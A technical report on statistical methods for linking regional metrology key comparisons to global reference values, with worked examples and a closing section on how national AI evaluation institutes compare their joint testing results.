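Most linking methods give nearly the same answer if the linking laboratories' results are close to the KCRV and their errors are consistent between the two comparisons. Otherwise, a regional participant's result can be satisfactory under one defensible method and unsatisfactory under another. The methods differ mainly in whether they carry a linking laboratory's small offset from the KCRV in the global comparison over to the region.

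### Carrying the offset over

Suppose a linking laboratory was 5 micrograms above the KCRV, and a regional participant later agrees exactly with that laboratory. If the laboratory had the same error both times, the participant is also 5 micrograms above the KCRV. If the 5 micrograms were a chance error that did not recur, the best estimate is that the participant matches the KCRV.

A linking invariant of h = x − y assumes that the whole offset recurs. Cox and Shirono compare their method with earlier proposals by Kharitonov and Chunovkina, Decker and colleagues, Elster and colleagues, and Sutton, which all carry the offset over in full. For a simple comparison, these proposals differ mainly in how they weight several linking laboratories. Cox and Shirono's own formula carries over only a fraction of the offset:

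fraction = r × u(y) / u(x)

When the two comparisons have equal uncertainties, the fraction is r. It is the slope of the regression line that predicts a laboratory's regional error from its global deviation. If the stated uncertainties and r are right, this fraction minimizes the uncertainty of the linked deviations.

The fraction should not normally exceed 1, but for CENAM in the volume comparison it is 0.8 × 0.31/0.17 = 1.46, using a questionable r of 0.8. The formula therefore turns an offset of 0.07 ml into a correction of 0.10 ml.

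### Two ways to read a degree of equivalence

The two approaches rest on different ideas of what a deviation from the KCRV means. One idea is that it estimates a real, lasting bias. Cox and Shirono trace this to a model by White, in which each result is the sum of the true value, the laboratory's bias and a random error. With n laboratories there are n results but n + 1 unknowns, so White adds the condition that the biases, each weighted by 1/u², sum to zero. The estimated biases are then the usual deviations, x − KCRV. Someone who reads the deviations this way will carry them over to the regional comparison, because a laboratory keeps its bias from one comparison to the next.

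The other idea is to treat the deviation as a test statistic. The analyst assumes that no laboratory has a bias beyond its stated uncertainty, and checks whether any result deviates too much for that assumption to be credible. If a laboratory passes, its result gives no evidence of such a bias, so the analyst carries over only what the correlation implies.

Within a global comparison, both readings lead to the same numbers, so the choice between them arises only when there is a regional comparison to link. Cox and Shirono prefer the second reading. If the deviations were known biases, laboratories ought to correct for them even after passing the test, and Cox and Shirono's impression is that in many fields they rarely do. This is weak evidence, since a laboratory may well leave a real bias uncorrected if it is small compared with the uncertainty.

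### When the choice makes no difference

For the 20-litre volume comparison, Cox and Shirono calculated the linking invariant in three ways:

| Method | Linking invariant (ml) |
|---|---|
| Cox and Shirono | 12.700 |
| Kharitonov and Chunovkina, Decker and colleagues | 12.701 |
| Elster and colleagues, Sutton | 12.704 |

The differences are tiny compared with the standard uncertainty of the linking invariant, which is about 0.11 ml. Unlike the second method, the third accounts for the influence of both CENAM and NMIA on the KCRV. This raises NMIA's share of the weight from 68% to 73%.

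The agreement is due partly to the small offsets and high r of both laboratories, and partly to luck. Compared with a simple subtraction, Cox and Shirono's formula lowers CENAM's linking invariant by 0.032 ml and raises NMIA's by 0.016 ml. Because NMIA has about twice the weight, the two changes cancel almost exactly.

### When the choice changes the verdict

Cox and Shirono also constructed an example in which the methods disagree. Five laboratories take part in a global comparison. The only linking laboratory reports 0.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, and the other four all report −1.3 with a standard uncertainty of 1.0. The weighted mean gives a KCRV of −0.65, with a standard uncertainty of 0.35. The linking laboratory is therefore 0.65 above the KCRV, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.69. Its normalized error (En) is 0.94, so it just passes.

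In the regional comparison, the linking laboratory again reports 0.0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. A regional participant reports 1.9 with a standard uncertainty of 1.0. If the link carries the whole offset over, the participant's deviation is:

d = 1.9 + (0.0 − 0.0) − (−0.65) = 2.55

With Cox and Shirono's formula, the participant's deviation is 1.9 + 0.65 × r. The table below gives this deviation and En for several values of r.

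| r | d, partial offset | En, partial offset | d, full offset | En, full offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.87 | 2.55 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 2.16 | 0.99 | 2.55 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 2.42 | 1.14 | 2.55 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 1.23 | 2.55 | 1.23 |

For any r up to about 0.4, the participant passes under Cox and Shirono's method and fails under the other. Above that, it fails under both, and at r = 1 the methods are identical.

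Carrying over the offset of 0.65 puts every regional participant 0.65 too high if the offset was a one-off error, while ignoring it puts them all too low by the same amount if it was a lasting bias that the laboratory had left out of its uncertainty budget. A lasting bias is a real possibility in this example, because the offset is 1.8 times its own standard uncertainty, and a laboratory without a bias would be that far from the KCRV only about once in fifteen comparisons.

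The case r = 0 is also odd because the linking laboratory's global result drops out of the calculation. The participant's deviation is then 1.9 − 0.0, its distance from the linking laboratory in the regional comparison. Taking part in the global comparison only qualified the linking laboratory to serve as the link. But organizers are supposed to choose linking laboratories for the stability of their scales, which should give them a high r. A laboratory whose errors are unrelated from one comparison to the next is a poor choice as the only link.

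One point in favour of the test-statistic reading is that leaving the linking laboratory out of the KCRV changes the estimated bias but not the outcome of the test. The laboratory has half the weight in the KCRV and so pulls it halfway towards its own result. Its result is 0.65 too high compared with the KCRV, but 1.3 too high compared with the other four laboratories alone. The task group led by Possolo suggested examining such "leave-one-out" deviations, and considered them likely to be more realistic estimates of the true difference. But the expanded uncertainty doubles along with the deviation, so En is still 0.94.

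The Eurasian power comparison, COOMET.EM-K5, shows that the issue can matter with real data. At a power factor of 0.5 lag, VNIIM and NIM had been 25 and 14 µW/VA below the KCRV in the 1990s. Velychko's link includes these offsets in full. Without them, the two linking invariants would be about −3 and +3 instead of −28 and −11, and every linked deviation at that power factor would be 14 to 25 µW/VA higher. The two laboratories would also agree much more closely. Applying the offsets in full assumes that the laboratories' errors stayed the same for at least 16 years. The link's uncertainty, however, includes both laboratories' full uncertainties from both comparisons, which is close to assuming r = 0. Each assumption is cautious in its own way, but the two are hard to reconcile.

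### Picking the best value for each pair

Steele and colleagues linked the two mercury comparisons, the global CCT-K3 and EUROMET Project 280, without using the KCRV. They took NIST's global result as the baseline and calculated a separate table of differences through each of the four linking laboratories. For each pair of laboratories, they proposed publishing the entry that shows the closest equivalence.

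They measure closeness by the half-width of an interval around zero that is wide enough to contain the difference with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This half-width grows with both the size of the difference and its uncertainty.

Steele and colleagues mainly argue that if only a global comparison can improve a laboratory's published standing, a laboratory with a disappointing result may wait ten years for another chance and has little reason to serve as a link in the meantime. The uncertainties in the European comparison were generally smaller, so many of the differences among the linking laboratories would have improved. They also point out that committees already tend to publish the best figures they can get from a single comparison.

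Taking the smallest of several estimates of the difference between two laboratories tends to understate that difference. Suppose that the laboratories clearly differ, and that four equally good links each add an independent error with a standard deviation s. The smallest of the four estimates is on average 1.03 × s too small. Its typical total error is 1.25 × s, which is larger than the 1.00 × s for a link chosen at random and the 0.50 × s for the mean of all four.

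Choosing the best result also misses more real discrepancies. Suppose that two laboratories really differ by three times the standard uncertainty of a single-link comparison, and that half of the squared uncertainty comes from the link. They would pass 15% of the time with one link, 36% of the time with the best of four links, and 3% of the time with the mean of the four. Steele and colleagues defend their rule as similar to the median, which also selects from an ordered list. But the median comes from the middle of the list, so errors in either direction tend to balance.

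In the volume comparison, the choice changes the verdict for a real pair, Sri Lanka's MUSSD and NIST. Through CENAM they differ by 1.01 ml, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.05 ml (En = 0.96). Through NMIA they differ by 1.07 ml, with an expanded uncertainty of 1.01 ml (En = 1.06). The rule would select CENAM and the pair would pass, but it fails with either the weighted mean of both links or the link with the smaller uncertainty, NMIA.

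The resulting table may also be inconsistent. For MUSSD and another global participant, which had reported 5.96 ml, the rule selects NMIA and gives a difference of 0.15 ml. The difference between MUSSD and NIST is 1.01 ml, which implies that the two global participants differ by 0.86 ml, but their measurements of the same pipette differed by 0.92 ml.

BIPM's present rules would not allow linking laboratories to improve their standing in this way. The alternative, a subsequent bilateral comparison, at least produces new data. The separate tables are still useful before anyone selects from them, because they show how much the result for each pair depends on the choice of link.

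### Bayesian models

Bodnar and Possolo compared a simple heuristic link, weighted least squares and a Bayesian model using results from CCM.M-K7, a comparison of stainless steel mass standards from 500 mg to 5 kg. The Bayesian model, which starts from assumptions about how the laboratories' effects are distributed and updates them with the data, gave the smallest uncertainties and the deviations closest to zero.

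These two properties are not evidence of greater accuracy. A model that treats laboratory effects as draws from a common distribution centred on zero will normally pull individual deviations towards zero and produce smaller uncertainties. This would explain both properties, although their one-page abstract doesn't discuss the cause or give any figures.

The pull can more than halve a laboratory's estimated deviation. If the deviation is 1.9 with a standard uncertainty of 1.12, as in the synthetic example at r = 0, and laboratory effects typically have a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is 0.84 with a standard uncertainty of 0.75. This is reasonable if the laboratory resembles the others. If it has a real problem, the model makes the problem look smaller, which is a drawback in a comparison meant to find such problems. A simulation with known biases would show how often this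 happens.

The model's clearer advantage is that it can account for dark uncertainty, which is scatter between laboratories beyond what their stated uncertainties explain. An ordinary weighted mean treats the stated uncertainties as correct, so if several laboratories have understated theirs, the reference value and the link will look more precise than they are. A model with an additional term for the unexplained scatter gives larger uncertainties when that scatter is present.

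### Re-estimating the reference value

Krystek and Bosse argue most directly for letting regional results change the KCRV. The linking laboratories have measured twice, so more is known about them than when the global comparison ended, and a method that keeps the old KCRV ignores this information. Their Bayesian method estimates both reference values together, using all the results and the covariances between each linking laboratory's two results.

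How much difference this would make depends on the correlations. Krystek and Bosse applied the method to two comparisons of 100 mm steel gauge blocks, with CENAM, NIST and Canada's NRC as linking laboratories. The laboratories had not reported covariances, so Krystek and Bosse set them to zero, although they considered this certainly wrong. The two comparisons can then be calculated independently, and the global reference value stays at 103.6 nanometres below the nominal length. If r had been 0.8 for all three laboratories, the same formulas would have moved it to 106.3 nanometres below. That shift is more than half the value's standard uncertainty of 4.9 nanometres, but small compared with the expanded uncertainties of the participants' deviations from the global value, which are at least 18 nanometres. In the volume comparison, using CENAM's and NMIA's regional results to revise the KCRV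 would change it by less than 0.01 ml.

The Mutual Recognition Arrangement forbids such revisions because they would change published results, and Krystek and Bosse acknowledge that this would be a problem for the BIPM's database. Judging by these two examples, the ban reduces accuracy only slightly. It also doesn't apply to parallel comparisons where neither is primary, such as two loops of a large comparison with different transfer standards, and Krystek and Bosse's method suits those well.

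### Matching the method to the situation

Thomas found that committees had settled each published link case by case. A simple method is often enough. In *The evaluation of degrees of equivalence in regional dosimetry comparisons*, Burns and Allisy-Roberts (2007) chose a simplified classical analysis for radiation dose measurements because it was adequate given the uncertainty of the data. A more elaborate calculation would have refined a correction that was small compared with the participants' uncertainties.

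A weighted mean of the differences x − y is a sensible default when the transfer standards are stable and there are two or more linking laboratories. Participants can check it by hand, and a linking laboratory's constant bias cancels whether or not the laboratory included it in its uncertainty budget. To test whether the treatment of the offset matters, organizers can multiply each linking laboratory's offset by (1 − fraction). If the result is small compared with every participant's expanded uncertainty, both approaches will give the same verdicts, except for participants very close to the limit.

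If the result is not small, the choice of method should depend on how reliable r is. Cox and Shirono's method is preferable if the linking laboratories have derived r from detailed uncertainty budgets and their regional measurements are fairly independent of the global ones. Cox and Shirono restrict it to cases in which someone has reported or assessed r. An analyst who enters zero because nobody supplied a value would be treating the entire offset as chance without evidence. If r is unknown, it is safer to carry the offset over and accept the larger uncertainty. When the verdict on a participant depends on the method, the report should give both results.

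Some situations call for other tools:

- Generalized least squares suits comparisons with several transfer standards, repeated measurements or known correlations between laboratories.
- If there is no reference value, the organizers can publish differences between pairs, using the same weighted link for all of them.
- A Bayesian model or another method with a term for dark uncertainty is worth the effort if the results scatter more than the stated uncertainties allow. It needs a statistician, and the report should state the assumed distribution of laboratory effects.

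Possolo's task group recommended that organizers agree in advance on how they will select a statistical method, but select it only after they have the results, because a model should fit the data. This makes sense for dark uncertainty, which nobody can see beforehand. But the treatment of offsets depends on how the linking laboratories work. The laboratories can describe this before anyone measures, so the protocol should specify how offsets will be treated.

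## Checking a link, and what to do when it fails

An error in the linking invariant moves every regional participant's result by the same amount, so the linked results can look orderly and still be wrong. Organizers can catch such an error mainly by comparing the linking laboratories with each other. With only one linking laboratory, organizers lose most of these checks, as a recent link for Argentina's gauge block measurements shows.

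### Four checks

Organizers should begin by asking whether the linking laboratories agree. Each has its own linking invariant h, and for two laboratories with independent errors the normalized error of the difference is:

En = (h₁ − h₂) / [2 × √(u²(h₁) + u²(h₂))]

In the 20-litre volume comparison, CENAM's and NMIA's invariants differ by 0.06 ml, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.49 ml. The absolute value of En is 0.12, so the invariants agree well.

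Whether a link passes the check can depend on which uncertainties go into the formula. In the Eurasian power comparison, the invariants from VNIIM and NIM differ by 17.3 µW/VA at a power factor of 0.5 lag. With the full uncertainties that Velychko used, En is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the link passes. With only the laboratories' estimates of their own reproducibility, En is about 2, and it fails. A pass with generous uncertainties means that they are large enough to cover the disagreement, but the laboratories' scales may still have shifted.

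A chi-squared test extends the check to any number of linking laboratories:

χ² = [(h₁ − h) / u(h₁)]² + [(h₂ − h) / u(h₂)]² + …

Here h is the weighted mean. With n laboratories and correct uncertainties, χ² should be about n − 1. In only one case in twenty does it exceed 3.8 for two laboratories, 6.0 for three or 7.8 for four. Dividing χ² by n − 1 gives the reduced chi-squared. Its square root, the Birge ratio, is the factor by which all the uncertainties would have to be multiplied to explain the scatter. For the volume comparison, χ² is 0.06. For the power comparison, it is between 1.0 and 1.5 with the full uncertainties, and between 15 and 20 counting only reproducibility.

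The test is weak when there are few linking laboratories. Suppose two linking laboratories have invariants with the same standard uncertainty, u. They fail the test only if their invariants differ by more than 2.8 × u. If one laboratory's scale has shifted by that much, the test detects it half the time, and the shift moves the link by twice the link's own standard uncertainty. A failure also doesn't show which laboratory has shifted, though a third laboratory helps identify it. In the SIM volume comparison, CENAM's and INMETRO's invariants agreed closely, so NIST was clearly the outlier.

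The next check is En for each linked participant. Some failures are normal, and *Guide to preparation of Key Comparison Reports in Dimensional Metrology* (Lewis and Coveney, 2020) would sometimes accept a value of 1.1. CCPR tolerates one outlying point in twenty if these points show no obvious pattern, such as one across wavelengths. Tests on individual results can also disagree with tests on the whole group. In a surface roughness comparison, BIPM considered a KRISS result whose En would have been 1.07 with the institute's published uncertainty. That result would still have counted towards the reference value, because the group's Birge ratio was within its limit.

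If most participants deviate in the same direction, either the link is wrong or the region shares an error. The participants' results look the same in both cases, so only the linking laboratories can help to determine which it is. In the Asia-Pacific volume comparison, five of the eight linked deviations were negative and three positive, which gives no reason to suspect either problem.

Finally, organizers can recalculate the link, leaving out each linking laboratory in turn. Without CENAM, every linked deviation in the Asia-Pacific volume comparison would rise by 0.02 ml, and without NMIA it would fall by 0.04 ml. In the SIM comparison, leaving out NIST would raise the link from 2.20 ml to about 2.28 ml. These changes are small compared with the participants' uncertainties, so they matter only for borderline results, such as the difference between MUSSD and NIST, which passes when linked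 through CENAM and fails when linked through NMIA.

With a single linking laboratory, the participants' En values are the only check left. Comparing invariants and calculating chi-squared both require at least two linking laboratories, and leaving out the only one removes the link. The En values test each participant's measurement and the link together, so an error in the measurement can offset an error in the link and produce a good result.

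### INTI's link through CENAM

Argentina's institute, INTI, has a link of this kind. *SIM.L-K1.2007.1 Bilateral Comparison (Length) 2018-2019* (Álvarez, Beer and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison that INTI arranged with Mexico's CENAM. INTI arranged it because its last gauge block comparison was about ten years old and covered lengths up to 100 mm, and it had since extended its published capability to 300 mm. The two institutes measured eleven steel blocks between August 2018 and June 2019. To measure a block, a laboratory presses it onto a flat plate so that it sticks, then measures its height in wavelengths of laser light.

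CENAM had also taken part in the global comparison, CCL-K1:2011, whose measurements ran from 2011 to 2014 according to BIPM's *CCL-K1.2011*. In *Evaluation for linking the bilateral SIM.L-K1:2007.1 to the CCL-K1:2011*, Álvarez and Bastida (2026) used CENAM's results from both comparisons to express INTI's results as deviations from the global reference value (KCRV).

The table breaks down the linked deviations, in nanometres. The difference between INTI and CENAM comes from the bilateral report. Subtracting it from the linked deviation gives CENAM's offset in the global comparison.

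| Bilateral block (mm) | Global block (mm) | INTI − CENAM | CENAM − KCRV | Linked deviation of INTI | Expanded uncertainty | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | +7 | +3 | 27 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 3 | −5 | +9 | +4 | 32 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | +21 | +21 | 65 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 100 | −5 | +21 | +16 | 67 | 0.23 |
| 150 | 152.4 | −39 | +18 | −21 | 96 | −0.22 |
| 300 (A) | 254 | −25 | +35 | +10 | 182 | 0.06 |
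| 300 (B) | 254 | +1 | +35 | +36 | 182 | 0.20 |

All seven results pass easily. Six of the deviations are positive, although INTI found a larger value than CENAM for only one block. The positive deviations therefore come mostly from CENAM's offsets, which Álvarez and Bastida carry over in full. If these offsets were chance errors that did not recur, INTI's deviations would lie between −39 and +1, and it would still pass.

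Álvarez and Bastida excluded blocks for which CENAM had an En above 1 in the global comparison, but they do not list them. Four of the eleven bilateral blocks (1.47, 6, 10 and 25 mm) have no linked result, either for this reason or because they had no suitable counterpart. The exclusion is defensible because a one-off error by CENAM on such a block would have directly affected INTI's result, and with one linking laboratory nobody can tell a one-off error from a recurring one. But the exclusion also removes the lengths at which CENAM looked least reliable, so the paper should have reported how many blocks it excluded.

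The global comparison had no 50 mm block, so Álvarez and Bastida scaled the 50 mm results to 100 mm by the ratio of the standard uncertainties. For CENAM these were 12.9 and 20.3 nm, a ratio of 1.57, so its result of 27 nm above nominal became 42.5 nm. This has little physical meaning, because a block's deviation from its nominal length depends on how the manufacturer finished it and doesn't grow with length. A laboratory's error may grow with length, so scaling the difference between the laboratories would make more sense. Here both institutes had reported 27 nm, so the scaled values cancel and the choice of what to scale didn't affect the deviation. The satisfactory En of 0.32 therefore isn't evidence that the scaling works, although Álvarez and Bastida present it as such.

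They compared the two 300 mm blocks with the 254 mm global block without scaling, because the lengths differ by less than a factor of two. The linking invariants are 230 and 782 nm. They differ because CENAM measured one block at 540 nm above its nominal length and the other at 12 nm below. If CENAM's error is proportional to length, its offset of 35 nm at 254 mm would be 41 nm at 300 mm, and that change is negligible compared with the expanded uncertainty of 182 nm. For lengths that differ by nearly a factor of two, comparing without scaling could miss almost half of the error.

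The paper also has a sign error in equation (2), which gives the uncertainty of the linking invariant. The equation adds twice the covariance of CENAM's two results, but it should subtract this term because the invariant is a difference.

The published numbers show that Álvarez and Bastida calculated with the minus sign. For the 300 mm blocks, the invariant's standard uncertainty is 51.7 nm, less than the 54.8 nm of CENAM's bilateral measurement alone. That would be impossible with a plus sign and a positive covariance. Anyone who applies the printed formula elsewhere will get too large an uncertainty. At 0.5 mm, for example, the invariant's published uncertainty is 9.3 nm. If CENAM's standard uncertainty was also 9.3 nm in both comparisons, the published value implies a correlation coefficient of 0.5, and the printed formula would give 16.1 nm.

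### What a very small chi-squared shows

Álvarez and Bastida report a reduced chi-squared of 0.08 for the short blocks and 0.12 for the long ones, with Birge ratios of 0.28 and 0.35. Both statistics measure how far INTI's deviations are from zero, relative to their standard uncertainties. Recalculating the reduced chi-squared from the published deviations gives 0.12 again for the long blocks but about 0.19 for the short ones. Either value for the short blocks supports the paper's conclusion that INTI's results scatter no more than their uncertainties allow.

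The values are surprisingly low. If the seven deviations were independent and their uncertainties correct, results this close to zero would occur less than 1% of the time. The uncertainties may be too large, but the deviations are also far from independent. One institute made all seven measurements with the same method, and two pairs of results share a global block. The two institutes also used nearly identical interferometers, so some of their errors probably cancel in the difference between their results.

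A small chi-squared is poor evidence that CENAM's scale was stable. If the scale had shifted between the two comparisons by one standard uncertainty at every length, in the direction that increases INTI's deviations, the reduced chi-squared for the short blocks would still be only about 1.1. At 0.5 mm, a shift of up to 24 nm, more than two and a half times CENAM's standard uncertainty, would leave INTI's En below 1. Chi-squared also does not depend on the signs of the deviations, so it would not show that all four short-block deviations are positive.

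Canada's NRC could have served as a second linking laboratory. It had piloted the long-block part of CCL-K1:2011, and it was the neutral party that received both institutes' results in the bilateral comparison. If it had also measured the blocks, the organizers could have compared its linking invariants with CENAM's. Without NRC's measurements, the best available evidence would be CENAM's records from the years between the two comparisons, such as its laser calibrations and its results in other comparisons.

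### A linking laboratory that disagrees with itself

VNIIM's results for ethanol in air conflicted between the global comparison CCQM-K4 and the European comparison EUROMET.QM-K4. This affected only VNIIM's own entries in the table, because the organizers linked the two comparisons without calculating a correction. The United Kingdom's NPL had piloted both, and the results of France's LNE supported the link. If the organizers had calculated a correction from three equally weighted laboratories, a third of the change in VNIIM's results between the two comparisons would have passed to every European participant.

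Thomas suggested keeping the later result, which makes sense if VNIIM had improved its measurements. But such an improvement would also make VNIIM unsuitable as a link, because its error would no longer be the same in both comparisons.

According to Thomas, the statistical method can use only common participants whose results were close in both comparisons. Taken literally, this lets organizers drop any laboratory that disagrees with the others, and the consistency checks will then succeed. Possolo's task group proposed a better principle for reference values, which is that a committee may exclude a result for a documented cause but not merely because it looks like an outlier. The same principle would suit links. If VNIIM had replaced its gas standards or received a contaminated cylinder, the organizers could leave it out and give the reason.

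If nobody finds a cause, the disagreement is evidence of how much linking laboratories can vary, and the link's uncertainty should reflect it. There are two common ways to do this. The organizers can multiply all the uncertainties by the Birge ratio, or they can add the same unexplained variance to each laboratory's. The choice can move the link itself, as the power comparison shows if the calculation starts from reproducibility alone:

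| Treatment | VNIIM's share of the weight | Linking invariant (µW/VA) | Standard uncertainty (µW/VA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 86% | −25.9 | 1.4 |
| Multiply by the Birge ratio | 86% | −25.9 | 6.0 |
| Add equal variance | 52% | −20.0 | 8.6 |

Adding variance seems more reasonable here. VNIIM's large weight comes from its low estimate of its own variation, and the disagreement casts doubt on that estimate. But with only two laboratories, the amount to add is very uncertain. If the resulting uncertainty is too large to be useful, the organizers can look for another linking laboratory or report the regional results without a global link.

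### A transfer standard that has changed

INTI had found one of the 300 mm blocks in its comparison to be 36 to 38 nm above nominal every year from 2016 to 2018. In the comparison, CENAM found it 12 nm below nominal and INTI 11 nm below. Álvarez and colleagues concluded that the block had shortened by about 49 nm after INTI's last check and before CENAM's measurement. Both institutes therefore measured the block after it changed, so the comparison remained valid.

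If the drop had come between CENAM's measurement and INTI's, INTI's linked deviation would have been about −13 nm instead of +36 nm. Both are far below the expanded uncertainty of 182 nm, so none of the statistical checks would have revealed the problem. INTI could have noticed it only from its own earlier measurements. This is a good reason for a pilot to measure the transfer standard both before it leaves and after it returns, even if the pilot's absolute uncertainty is large.

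Organizers can correct for a standard that drifts steadily by fitting a slope to the drift. They can treat a standard that changed suddenly as two standards, as long as some laboratory measured it both before and after the change. If neither is possible, they may have to discard the standard. Under BIPM's rules, organizers should plan for a failure in advance. Once the results are in, they may change or remove values, or abandon the comparison, only if all participants agree and there is clear evidence that the standard failed or that something else invalidated the measurements.

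### Repeating a comparison

When the participant is the cause, the usual remedy is a subsequent bilateral comparison, which should take place as soon as possible after the current one ends.

Repeating a comparison does not always resolve the problem. The *Final report on APMP.L-K1.1* describes a follow-up to an earlier Asia-Pacific gauge block comparison, in which seven institutes measured ten blocks. The organizers still had to exclude some results from the reference values because their En was too large, and the institutes that submitted them began to investigate. For a further follow-up in this series, APMP.L-K1.1.2011, APMP lists Japan's NMIJ as pilot and Singapore's institute as "neutral bystander". A third party is useful in a comparison between two laboratories because the pilot is also a participant and could otherwise see the other laboratory's result before submitting its own.

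Passing the repeat is weak evidence unless the laboratory has found and corrected a fault. A sound laboratory that failed by chance will pass the repeat 19 times out of 20. But a laboratory with a bias as large as the expanded uncertainty of its deviation will also pass about half the time without changing anything. The report on a repeat should therefore explain what went wrong the first time. If nobody knows, averaging the two results is fairer than using the second alone.

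The repeat usually connects to the reference value through a single partner laboratory, so it has the same weakness as INTI's link. The best partner has had stable results since the original comparison, and its uncertainty is small compared with the failure under investigation.

### Leave-one-out degrees of equivalence

The leave-one-out deviations that Possolo's task group suggested check the global comparison, because each one is the difference between a laboratory's result and a reference value calculated from the other laboratories' results. This differs from leaving a linking laboratory out of the link, which doesn't change the reference value.

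In the invented example that opens this report, laboratory A is 5 micrograms below the reference value, with an expanded uncertainty of 11.5. Compared with B and C alone, it is 15 micrograms below, with an expanded uncertainty of 34.6. En is −0.43 in both comparisons. The larger deviation still matters for linking, because A's offset from the reference value passes to the regional participants.

The task group suggested these values as diagnostics, not as replacements for the published ones. Leave-one-out values have larger uncertainties, can complicate linking, and give each laboratory a different reference value. For example, B's leave-one-out deviation is +36 micrograms, so A and B appear to differ by 51 micrograms, although their results differ by only 35.

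The proposal for version 1.2 of CIPM MRA-G-11 would have required committees to check their reference values with accepted diagnostics, and gave leave-one-out values as an example. The proposal does not appear to have been adopted. In September 2023, *An Interpretation of CIPM MRA-G-11*, from the ionizing radiation committee, CCRI, still described the 2021 text as current, and version 1.1 contains no such requirement. Committees may still use leave-one-out values. Some of the task group's other concerns appear in guidance from the thermometry committee, CCT, which prefers a statistical model with random laboratory effects and asks analysts to account for dark uncertainty.

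### Who decides and what is published

The pilot makes the first decisions. Participants normally submit their results within six weeks of finishing their measurements. If a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its numbers but does not reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy, so that the laboratory cannot adjust its result towards the expected value. In length metrology, Lewis and Coveney allow four weeks for this check and rule out repeated attempts. Once the pilot has circulated the first table of results, participants can correct only obvious slips, such as typing errors, and the final report must describe any correction.

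The report then passes through three stages:

- Draft A is confidential to the participants, who must all agree on it. They can object here to the choice of linking laboratories or to the treatment of a doubtful result.
- Draft B goes to the Consultative Committee or its working group. Institutes can already use it to support their published capabilities, but the degrees of equivalence stay provisional until the committee approves them.
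- The Final Report appears in the BIPM's database with the linked degrees of equivalence and their graphs. BIPM also recommends publishing it in a journal.

The committees organize the review differently. For length, the regional technical committee first endorses a regional report, then two reviewers examine it in detail, and a working group of the CCL gives final approval. For ionizing radiation, the responsible section of CCRI approves regional key comparisons in the same way as its own. For mass and related quantities, CCM's *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022) lists reviews by the participants, the responsible working group, the executive secretary and a further working group on strategy. If a disagreement remains after these reviews, the CIPM decides.

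A link that appears only in a journal or conference paper does not have this approval. The bilateral report from 2021 gives INTI's and CENAM's deviations from the mean of their two results. It calls this mean a key comparison reference value, although under BIPM's rules only a CIPM comparison can produce one. Álvarez and Bastida supply the missing connection to the global value, but they do not say whether a committee approved their calculation.

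The length committee also asks for an Executive Report, usually about six months after the Final Report. In it, the pilot states whether each institute's results support its published capabilities and lists any corrective actions still open. An institute with a poor result can fix the fault, claim a larger uncertainty or ask for the capability to be suspended. The delay gives the institute time to make simple corrections before the Executive Report.

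## How AI evaluation bodies compare their results now

Government institutes that evaluate AI models have published three joint testing exercises since 2024. They wanted to improve their testing methods rather than measure how much their results differ, so the reports contain few direct comparisons. In a few cases, two or three institutes ran the same test on the same model. These cases are the closest to the comparisons that metrologists link.

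### The Network and its agreed practices

The institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK also became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

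CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, was the host in San Diego. It is part of NIST, which served as a linking laboratory in several of the metrology comparisons described earlier. NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations and said that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network.

In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, which is mainly for third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists its four subjects:

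- defining the objective of an evaluation and choosing suitable benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks)
- making evaluations comparable, both in how the model generates its answers and in how evaluators score them
- capability elicitation, which means adjusting the test until the model performs as well as it can
- running the evaluation, keeping logs and finding faults.

The guidance on comparability serves some of the same purpose as a comparison protocol. If all institutes follow it, their results should differ less. To find out how much difference remains, they have to test the same model and compare the scores.

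Members also published papers on three open questions. Singapore's paper covers testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. This changes what an evaluator measures, because two products built on one model can behave differently. Canada's paper argues for as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive material such as test data on chemical weapons. Such exceptions would make it harder for several institutes to use the same test. France's paper recommends that evaluators with limited resources start with light tests and ask which results would change a decision. An institute following this advice could easily drop a repeat of another institute's test, although linking comparisons depends on such repeats.

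### The first two exercises

In the November 2024 pilot exercise, the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who did what in all three exercises. It reports that the US ran a test in 14 languages and that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot report mentions input from other members but names only the three leaders.

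Llama was a good test object because its developer, Meta, has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can keep a copy and test it again years later. A frozen model, one whose weights and settings are fixed, is more stable than most of the resistors and pipettes used in metrology comparisons. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can change the model, and evaluators may not notice.

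Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its main part, which tested whether two models refuse harmful requests in ten languages. The institutes translated most of the 699 prompts into the nine languages besides English. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot. An AI model then judged each answer, and people in the participating institutes checked the judgements. For both models, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

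Australia repeated the test in Mandarin Chinese and Japan repeated it in Japanese. Both used Singapore's settings but ran the model on slightly different software and hardware, to find out whether this inference environment affects the results. Two laboratories might measure the same resistor for a similar reason. Singapore took part in both pairs, so one could compare Japan's results with Australia's through Singapore's, provided that Singapore's set-up shifts the scores by the same amount in both languages.

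Judging such a comparison requires knowing how much the scores vary when a single institute repeats the test. The organizers ran the English test three times and the Japanese one twice, found the results "sufficiently consistent", and used a single run for the analysis. A standard deviation between runs would have been more useful, because it would show how large a difference between Singapore and Japan must be to stand out from the variation between runs.

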